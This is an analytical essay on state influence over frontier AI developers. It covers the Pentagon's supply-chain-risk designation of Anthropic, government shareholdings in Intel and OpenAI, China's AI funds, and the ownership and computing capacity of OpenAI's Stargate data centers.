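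The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. The California record seems stronger on that question, because the memorandum behind the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the reasons its risk had grown. The majority's reading of the 2018 law is also a problem because it could cover any developer, since they all shape their next models in training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

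On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that sided with the executive. For now Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain, while the California ruling rejects the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by military contractors.

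Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the $100 million a year that its contract could have brought in. It made this estimate in a lawsuit where it needed to show harm, and the figure assumes that the boycott takes effect. But one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration before the court intervened.

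Contractors may avoid Anthropic even where the law lets them use it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that sells to both the military and private customers may find dropping the products easier than proving that none of its military work involved Claude.

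Anthropic remains a frontier developer despite these restrictions. The government told Judge Lin that the company's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. She answered that her order had been holding back the restrictions. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier developer could survive the full set of penalties. The government has also been inconsistent. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and by November the administration planned to count the company among its national champions abroad.

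### Does having several suppliers give a government leverage?

A government that depends on one developer has to accept its prices and conditions. If it can turn to others, each developer has a reason to offer better terms. A government should therefore want several suppliers, and might pay to keep a weaker one going.

A government department's leverage over an AI developer depends on how close the next best model is in value. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to the department and the next best is worth 90 at the same price. If the first developer insists on a restriction that lowers its model's value by 5, the department should accept, because 95 is still more than 90. If the second model is worth 97, the department should switch.

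When Hegseth was negotiating with Amodei, Claude was, by most press accounts, the only frontier model working on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon therefore had four suppliers but could immediately use only one for its most sensitive work. Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, and the department kept negotiating after the designation. The other suppliers became realistic replacements once they too had access to the classified networks.

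The dispute supports part of the leverage argument, since having several suppliers let the Pentagon refuse Anthropic's terms and move its work elsewhere within months. But it did not lead the Pentagon to protect competition among them. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A buyer that wanted to keep all four companies available for later contracts would have had good reason to stop at not buying, but Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from private customers.

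The episode may also leave the government with less choice among the remaining suppliers. If they all accept the same "any lawful use" clause because they fear a designation, they will still differ in price and quality but not in the safeguards they require. Developers with stricter policies may decide not to sell to the military.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) suggests that governments could instead get leverage from holding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A government with the weights can keep running the model even if the developer changes its policy or fails. It would still need a developer willing to train new models, and the supply of future versions was the appeals court's concern about Claude.

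### Fifty-one weapons makers and a new rocket company

The US defense industry shows how government buying can affect the number of suppliers. The Defense Department's 2022 report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* found that the number of large aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5 after the early 1990s. The number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to 3, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers fell from 8 to 3. Most of the companies merged rather than closed. Military budgets shrank after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon officials told executives to expect fewer contractors. The department then let merging companies charge some of their restructuring costs to its contracts.

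In 2006 NASA took another approach to delivering cargo to the International Space Station. It offered up to $278 million to SpaceX, a four-year-old company that had yet to reach orbit, and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. It would pay each company a fixed sum only after the company completed an agreed milestone, such as raising private money or passing a test. Kistler failed to raise enough, and NASA ended its agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million. NASA offered most of the unspent money in a new competition, which Orbital Sciences won.

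In December 2008, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and 8 from Orbital for $1.9 billion, before either company had flown a cargo craft there. SpaceX first reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. NASA had paid a little under half of each company's development costs.

| | Typical large weapons program | NASA commercial cargo | Pentagon AI awards of July 2025 |
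|---|---|---|---|
| Companies chosen | A few at first, then one winner | Two, with one replaced | Four |
| What the government pays for | Often the company's costs plus a fee | Completed milestones, then deliveries | Adapting existing models to military work |
| Company's share of development costs | Small | More than half | Nearly all of the underlying model |
| Other customers | Mostly allied governments | Anyone who needs a launch | Businesses and consumers |
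| Chance for a new supplier | Often none for decades | A new competition after one company failed | Possible with each new model, after security approval |

Three of NASA's contract terms mattered most for the entry of new companies. Paying by milestone limited how much NASA could lose on a bad choice, so it could take a chance on a company with no record. Ordering from two suppliers gave both a reason to finish. Each company also kept its designs and could sell to others, so it didn't depend on NASA's orders alone. In weapons programs, by contrast, a company that loses a fighter competition may wait a generation for the next one, with few other buyers for its skills. The winner often controls the technical data needed for repairs and upgrades, which makes that company hard to replace.

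The contract terms don't explain the whole difference, because the Pentagon was cutting its purchases while NASA needed a new service to replace the Space Shuttle. NASA's program also didn't prevent later consolidation. Northrop Grumman, one of the five remaining large defense contractors, bought Orbital's successor in 2018. SpaceX came to dominate the launch market and acquired xAI in 2026, so a company that NASA helped establish now owns one of the Pentagon's four AI suppliers.

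Like NASA's program, the 2025 AI awards fund several companies that also have other customers, which makes a collapse like the one in weapons less likely. But the awards were not designed to bring in a new developer. All four companies already had frontier models, and a $200 million award would cover only a tenth of the cost of a leading model in 2025, which Public AI put at $2 billion. To match NASA's share, a government would have to contribute nearly $1 billion to each new company. Because frontier models become outdated quickly, it would also have to pay by milestone for several generations of models, or promise to buy enough that private investors would fund them.

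## Government shareholdings in AI developers in the United States and China

Unlike a procurement contract, which ends when the company has delivered and the government has paid, a shareholding has no end date. A government that buys new shares in a developer gives the company capital it never has to repay, and gains or loses with the company's value. Depending on the terms, the government may also get votes, a board seat or a veto.

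Equity helps a struggling company more than a loan of the same size. A developer that borrows $1 billion to train a model that fails still owes $1 billion. If the state had bought shares instead, it would bear the loss and the developer could try again, provided somebody paid for the next model. State equity can therefore keep weak developers in business longer than a loan would.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control the government has. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing unit and named one of its three directors. The US government owns about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel but has no board seat. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

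### Intel, the largest completed American deal

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 10 percent of the company. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the department has no right to inside information and must vote with Intel's board on most matters. The department received about two-thirds of the shares at closing and receives the rest as Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion.

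Court documents described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) show that the government paid for its stake in Intel with $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. The Commerce Department told Intel that the deal was not a negotiation. In return, the government dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant. A judge is due to hear a case over the stake on December 10, 2026.

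US officials have been closely involved in Intel's business, although the formal terms of the government's shareholding make it look like a passive investor. *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, 龙's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Intel's chief executive travels to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked for an exemption from a planned 100 percent tariff on chips, President Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asked him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple had agreed to work with Intel (Mion, 2026, *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*), and competing manufacturers will lose any orders that Apple moves there.

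It is hard to know how much of this help the shareholding caused. Officials wanted more chips made in America anyway, and they were pressing Apple at about the time the government took its stake. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment the month after the government bought in, and Intel's executives said that without money from the government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, they would have had to cut capital spending sharply. Even so, Intel's contract manufacturing business lost $10.4 billion over four quarters.

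### Why a part-owner may disfavor rivals

The entry model used earlier for subsidies gives a rough idea of the incentive from ownership. Four equal developers each earn an operating profit of 4 and spend 4 on each generation of model. If one leaves, the other three earn 6.25 each. A state that owns 5 percent of one survivor gains 5 percent of the extra 2.25, or about 0.11 per generation. Customers lose about 3.9 from the higher price and the purchases they no longer make.

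A government that cared equally about its income and its citizens' losses would not want a rival to leave on these terms. But it might care less about the losses if most of the customers were foreign. Officials may also watch the visible value of the stake more closely than a loss spread over millions of customers.

If the state instead owns 5 percent of all four developers, it has no financial reason to favor one of them over another. But it gains if one leaves, because the industry's total profit after fixed costs rises from zero to 6.75. The state's share of that is 0.34, three times what it gained with a stake in one company. The state also has a reason to discourage newcomers, because a fifth developer in which it held no shares would reduce the value of all four stakes and cost it about 0.24 per generation.

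The financial incentive created by a government shareholding matters most where officials have wide discretion. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model and imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a delay that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost a 5 percent shareholder about $4.3 billion. If the government owned no Anthropic shares, delaying an Anthropic model would cost it nothing and might raise the value of its OpenAI stake.

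Supporters of state ownership also think it would give the government leverage over how companies release powerful models, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Yet the government delayed models from both companies without owning any part of either. Owning a stake seems more likely to make it less willing to intervene than to add much to its power.

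### The talks about OpenAI and other laboratories

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "public wealth fund", and in July the Financial Times reported that it had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Under that plan, other leading American developers would give similar stakes. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

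Altman's stated reason is that the public should share in the gains from AI. Trump also said in June that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund.

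OpenAI may have had other motives. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to take 50 percent of the largest AI companies' stock through a one-time tax, which makes a voluntary 5 percent look small. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that investors would see a stake as a sign that the government supported OpenAI and would steer contracts to it before its planned stock market listing. He cites what officials did for Intel as an example.

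Mallaby's theory fits the form of the proposal, because donating shares would bring OpenAI no capital but would give the government an interest in its success. Jonathan Hillman, who keeps the council's record of government stakes, argues on the same podcast that such deals need both a strategic purpose and a shortage of private capital. OpenAI does not seem short of capital, since it announced a $122 billion fundraising, though Mallaby estimates that it had raised only about a third of that.

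The plan has attracted many objections. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, opposes government equity in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told Mueller that he does not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time, so it is unclear what the public would receive. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud company, told Axios that a stake would give one developer the government's endorsement while others struggle to get chips. Sherman's employer competes for computing customers, but his objection would still partly apply if the government took an equal stake in every leading developer, because smaller companies would lack that endorsement.

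Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the plan. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had never discussed a stake. A deal would probably also need an act of Congress. By early December 2026, no agreement giving the US government shares in a frontier developer had become public.

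Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* counts 37 announced deals for US government stakes, worth about $27.6 billion, since January 2025, but some are only preliminary. For instance, Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* lists seven companies in the AI supply chain that had signed letters of intent but still had to negotiate terms.

| Company | Government stake | Status |
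|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10 percent, for $8.9 billion in grants | Completed in August 2025, with some shares still to be released |
| Nine quantum computing companies | Stakes through the Commerce Department | Announced, but some closer to term sheets than signed agreements |
| GlobalFoundries and six other AI suppliers | Stakes through the Commerce Department | Letters of intent |
| OpenAI | 5 percent, donated | Proposed by the company |
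| Anthropic, Google and Meta | Similar stakes under OpenAI's plan | No company has agreed |

### China's funds and "platform state capitalism"

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The money came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, which had raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. In June 2026 the AI fund was reportedly finalizing talks to join the first outside funding round of DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models (Zhang, 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*).

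Public AI puts the cost of a leading model at $2 billion. At that price, the whole fund could pay for about four, but it also has to cover other investments, from chip design to AI applications.

Local governments in China invest separately. According to March 2025 news reports, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing developer, that month. Cities compete to attract promising companies, so a developer that one city turns down can ask another. This competition probably supports more developers than a single national fund would, though $250 million is an eighth of Public AI's figure for one leading model.

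Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calls China's approach "platform state capitalism". She compares the government to the operator of a large digital platform, such as an app store. In her account, the government first attracts firms with subsidies and other incentives, then regulates how they deal with one another and restricts their exit to protect the ecosystem's advantage. By "exit" she appears to mean leaving the Chinese ecosystem, for example by moving technology abroad, rather than going out of business.

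On her account, the DeepSeek investment is meant to strengthen more than one company. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. If developers around the world build on those models, demand for Chinese chips may grow. A state that owns shares in chipmakers as well as DeepSeek can also profit when other Chinese developers, such as Zhipu or Moonshot, buy Chinese chips. It therefore has less reason to hold those developers back than a state that owns shares in only one developer.

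Zhang treats this coordination as an answer to critics who point to waste and corruption in China's earlier chip funds. There is plenty of evidence for that criticism. In 2022 Chinese authorities opened a corruption investigation into Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker backed by local government, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory but closed in 2021 without producing chips commercially.

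She explains what the new AI fund is for, but does not show that officials have become better at choosing companies or less open to bribes. The fund's capital even comes from the Big Fund. A coherent strategy can still waste a great deal of money, as China's shipbuilding policy did.

DeepSeek also does not fit well as an example of a platform that draws firms in, because it had become a leading developer before it took any outside investment. The state's money would support an existing leader. Zhang calls it naive to see the deal as simple support for a national champion, but the deal could both support a champion and draw firms in.

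### Buying into leaders, or funding many entrants

A US government stake in OpenAI would not immediately change the number of frontier developers, but it could reduce that number later if investors and customers took the stake as a promise of future help and moved away from OpenAI's competitors. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce that danger, but a newcomer would then face rivals in which the government had a financial interest. Sanders's tax might also discourage newcomers. Although it is meant to be paid only once, investors in a young developer might fear that a second tax would take half of their shares too.

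In China, local funds can raise the number of AI developers early, before anyone knows which are good. Some may leave the market when the money runs short or when the national fund concentrates on a few companies. China's shipyards followed roughly this course. AI developers should leave sooner than shipyards did, though a city government that owns shares in a developer may keep funding it to avoid admitting a loss.

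Even a large first wave of entrants adds frontier developers only if some of them get close to the best models, which is hard while many teams share the money. The state could wait to see which teams do well and then give them much more, but officials would have to stop funding the others, including companies in which their own governments hold shares.

China's exit restrictions could make this selection harsher. The Finnish developer Silo AI was able to sell itself to the American company AMD, but a Chinese developer that runs out of money may not be allowed to sell itself abroad, and would then have to find a domestic rescuer or close. The restrictions keep successful developers in China, but they also make some investors more reluctant to fund new ones.

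## The Stargate venture and the concentration of computing capacity

President Trump announced Stargate, a program to build data centers for OpenAI, at the White House in January 2025, though the US government owns no part of it. Its partners were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi. They planned to spend up to $500 billion on as much as 10 gigawatts of capacity, slightly less than New York City's peak demand for electricity. According to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), disputes over control and ownership delayed the project.

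OpenAI and Oracle went ahead anyway, apparently building outside the joint venture and without SoftBank, although OpenAI still called the data centers "Stargate sites", according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, worth more than $300 billion over five years. Two months later OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites*. By then "Stargate" mostly referred to many separate contracts, under which other companies build data centers and OpenAI pays to use them, rather than to a single company.

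The plans have kept changing. In early 2026 OpenAI gave up an expansion of its first site, in Abilene, Texas. In August it leased a much larger campus in Ohio. After several candidates who wanted to restrict data centers won in the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity plans for 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*, 2026). It also published new commitments to the communities around its sites, which it now calls "compute campuses" (Combs, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, 2026).

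### Who owns what, and who loses if demand falls

Crusoe built the data center at Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The other sites divide the work in similar ways, and each company bears a different risk.

| Company | Role | Main loss if demand for AI falls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses the computing | Payments for capacity it no longer needs |
| Oracle | Owns the chips at five sites | Outdated chips and a customer that may not pay |
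| SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy | Own the chips at two sites and will own the leased Ohio campus | Empty buildings and idle power plants |
| Crusoe, Vantage and other developers | Build the remaining sites | Rent from the sites they own |
| Nvidia | Sells chips and guarantees part of the Ohio campus | Chip sales, and up to $105 billion on the guarantee |

Lenders come behind all of them, and lose money when a borrower's income and assets no longer cover its debt.

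The campus in Pike County, Ohio, has the most detailed public terms. OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing there for 20 years, with 10 gigawatts of new power generation to supply it (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when that part is ready, so SB Energy and its lenders bear the cost of construction and any delay.

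Lenders might hesitate to finance a building for a tenant that depends on new investment to pay its rent. Nvidia therefore guarantees part of the value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has an option to do the same for the other 3.75. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains how the guarantee works. Suppose the guarantee sets the minimum value of a lease at $50 billion and OpenAI goes bankrupt. If a new tenant will pay only $30 billion, Nvidia pays the other $20 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but it probably couldn't if it were bankrupt.

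Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the guarantee includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on the property's value. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* says that it covers the value of the buildings but not what OpenAI owes. Nvidia's description is probably more reliable because Nvidia signed the contract. The guarantee does not cover the chips, which could bring the cost of the campus above $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026).

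The companies also invest in one another. OpenAI put $500 million into SB Energy, and Nvidia is adding $1.5 billion. SB Energy will rent its campus to OpenAI, which will fill it only with Nvidia's chips. When reports in July put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Investors had good reason to worry, because the guarantee would cost Nvidia most if demand for AI fell everywhere. New tenants would then be scarce, and Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips.

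### The government's part

The White House had little to do with the Abilene site, where builders began clearing land in spring 2024, before Trump won that year's election. The announcement may have reassured investors and suppliers, but nobody has measured by how much.

The federal government has done much more in Ohio. The Department of Energy is leasing land at a former uranium enrichment plant to a company affiliated with SB Energy. In return, SB Energy will fund faster cleanup of the site and $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026). In June 2026 the campus became the first computing project in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes a timetable for them. FAST-41 does not waive any environmental law, and in July Ohio's environmental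 agency found one water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information.

The largest sum comes from Japan, which is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants under a trade agreement in which it promised investment in exchange for lower American tariffs. MeriTalk reports that the department describes the power plants and transmission lines as privately funded. American taxpayers may pay nothing for them, but the US government used its power over tariffs to obtain the money. The amount is almost four times the $8.9 billion in grants that the government exchanged for its Intel shares.

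This help went to SB Energy, the campus's landlord, before it went to an AI developer. When the department announced the project in March, no company had publicly committed to using the whole campus. OpenAI was an obvious candidate because of its ties to SoftBank, but SB Energy could in principle have leased the site to one of OpenAI's rivals.

The U.S. government controls whether Stargate sites abroad can get American chips. Trump personally brokered the 2025 deal for a site in the United Arab Emirates, although the United States had earlier restricted chip sales there because of the country's close ties to China (Gulf Today, *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres*, 2025).

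Other public bodies have held Stargate back. In New Mexico, Oracle plans to run a campus on fuel cells that need natural gas. The state has twice refused to let the gas pipeline connect on state land, most recently in July 2026, according to ServerNews, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. Despite the White House's support for Stargate, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also objected to a simplified approval, and a full review would take 18 to 24 months.

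Calling Stargate "state-backed" is misleading if it means that the US government pays for the venture or shares its losses. No direct federal spending on the data centers has come to light. "State-assisted" fits the Ohio campus, which received government help with land, permits and trade policy. "State-backed" fits the Emirati site better, because a company backed by the Emirati state is building it.

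### What has been built

The research organization Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites under development in April, and Epoch AI has since changed several of its estimates.

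| Site | Running | Planned H100-equivalents | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | About 1.02 million | 1.02 million | All eight buildings probably in use since November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | None by July | 3.6 million | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | None by July | 5.1 million | Under construction, with no approved gas supply |
| Milam County, Texas | None by April | 2.5 million | Under construction |
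| Port Washington, Wisconsin | None by April | 2.6 million | Under construction, with its grid connection not yet approved |
| Saline Township, Michigan | None by April | 2.9 million | Under construction, with local opposition |
| Lordstown, Ohio | None by April | Under 0.3 million | Some land cleared |
| Pike County, Ohio | None | No estimate | Leased, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 |

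If the sites in the middle of the table are still empty, about 6 percent of the computing capacity planned for the first seven sites is running. Epoch AI expects most of the rest by the end of 2028. These figures exclude Pike County, where construction should last until 2032.

Even the figure for Abilene is partly an estimate. In September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI infers from the speed of earlier construction that the last two began operating by November. The same kind of inference was wrong in mid-April, when Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. It later lowered that count to two and dated the next two to May, because Oracle said in late April that 200 megawatts were operational, about what two buildings use.

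The projected capacity of the Stargate campus in New Mexico depends heavily on a gas supply that is not yet in place. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by late 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimate allows an extra year beyond the date in one of the permits, but SemiAnalysis expects the lack of gas to delay the campus by one or two years. Trucks could bring liquefied gas in the meantime, but only enough for 100 to 200 megawatts, and each 100 megawatts would need about 55 tankers a day.

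*Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the Wisconsin site may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because the regulator has not approved the infrastructure that would connect it to the grid. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reports that trouble with a utility also delayed a separate $20 billion data center that OpenAI wants in Georgia. All three sites are short of energy connections and approvals rather than money.

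### How much of the frontier's computing OpenAI has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented the chips. The last column shows each developer's share of the total for all five.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
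| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,200, equivalent to four or five equal-sized developers. Including Chinese and smaller developers would lower the index. OpenAI may not have had the largest share, since its range overlaps almost entirely with Google DeepMind's.

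Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of all AI computing in operation at 10 to 15 percent. The five developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to social media feeds, smaller developers' models and many other uses.

Stargate provided only a small part of OpenAI's computing capacity in December 2025, when the Abilene site had about 255,000 H100-equivalents running, or 15 percent of what OpenAI used. Most of the capacity came from ordinary rental agreements with cloud companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. Abilene has since grown fourfold, so Stargate's share has probably risen.

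Anthropic may have closed much of the gap in 2026. Some outside forecasts in Epoch AI's May article put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* in November, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. There is no comparable estimate yet of what all five developers use now.

More recent data from Epoch AI cover individual sites and rank SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, first in the world with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Abilene is second, followed by Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana with 818,000, then one Meta site and one Microsoft site with about 770,000 each.

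Chinese sites are far smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and its site at Wuhu about 53,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A third, at Ulanqab, started in November with 48,000. Together, the three have less than a fifth of Abilene's capacity. Comparing single sites probably understates what Chinese developers can use, because they can combine several sites and rent chips abroad where American rules allow it.

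Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so both depend on renting capacity from companies that may also compete with them.

### Do long reservations keep rivals out?

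Foreclosure means keeping rivals from an input or customer they need. OpenAI could foreclose other developers if it reserved so much of the supply of chips, memory or power that they could not get enough, and if suppliers were slow to produce more.

OpenAI's largest rivals have not run out of computing capacity. SpaceXAI built the world's biggest site without a White House launch or a partnership on the scale of Stargate. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it also rented all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a further $35 billion expansion for Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026). When OpenAI gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

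The reservations also look smaller as a share of a growing supply. The first seven Stargate sites should have about 18 million H100-equivalents when finished, nearly as much AI computing capacity as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubles every year, it will reach about 160 million by the end of 2028, and the seven sites will hold 11 percent of it. If the stock keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, their share will be about 3 percent.

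The contracts for the Ohio campus restrict chipmakers more than developers. The campus may use only Nvidia's chips, which excludes AMD and other suppliers, but Nvidia can still sell to Anthropic or Meta. Nvidia's guarantee gives it a reason to favor OpenAI when chips are scarce, since it may have to pay if OpenAI fails. But it also gives Nvidia a reason to want OpenAI's rivals to stay healthy, because one of them might have to take over the lease.

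Foreclosure is a more serious possibility for memory chips. In October 2025 the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK joined Stargate with plans to expand production to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, according to OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025). Press estimates at the time put this at about 40 percent of world output. New factories take years to build, so an order of that size could leave less memory for other buyers in the meantime. However, these are only plans, and OpenAI may need far less if its data centers are late.

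A developer that supplies its own power takes less from others. At least three Stargate sites will generate their own electricity from gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and SB Energy has promised to make spare power in Ohio available to the grid. But every new power plant needs turbines and transformers that another project might have bought.

Smaller developers have a stronger complaint than OpenAI's main rivals. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. If a new developer spends four-fifths of its budget on renting chips, that rise adds 24 percent to its costs. In the entry model used earlier for subsidies, the fixed cost per generation would rise from 4 to 4.96. Four firms would each earn only 4, too little to cover that cost, so the market would support three firms, each earning 6.25.

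This pressure comes from high demand, and Anthropic adds to it as much as OpenAI does. It would exist without help from the US government. SpaceXAI has found it worthwhile to rent computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google, which may leave it with less for its own models. The developers that keep up either have a rich parent company or can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors and customers.

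Reservations may matter more in a few years. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing, and their share grows by about a third each year. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Few other developers could then reach the frontier unless the two leaders rented computing to them. But this assumes that both companies can keep paying for such growth, and OpenAI's delays make it doubtful that money alone would be enough.

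### Branches abroad

Stargate's largest confirmed foreign branch is in the United Arab Emirates. G42, a technology company backed by the Emirati state, is building it in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. The partners planned to finish the first 200 megawatts in 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction on November 18. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips by early 2028. G42 will probably own the chips, and OpenAI will use them.

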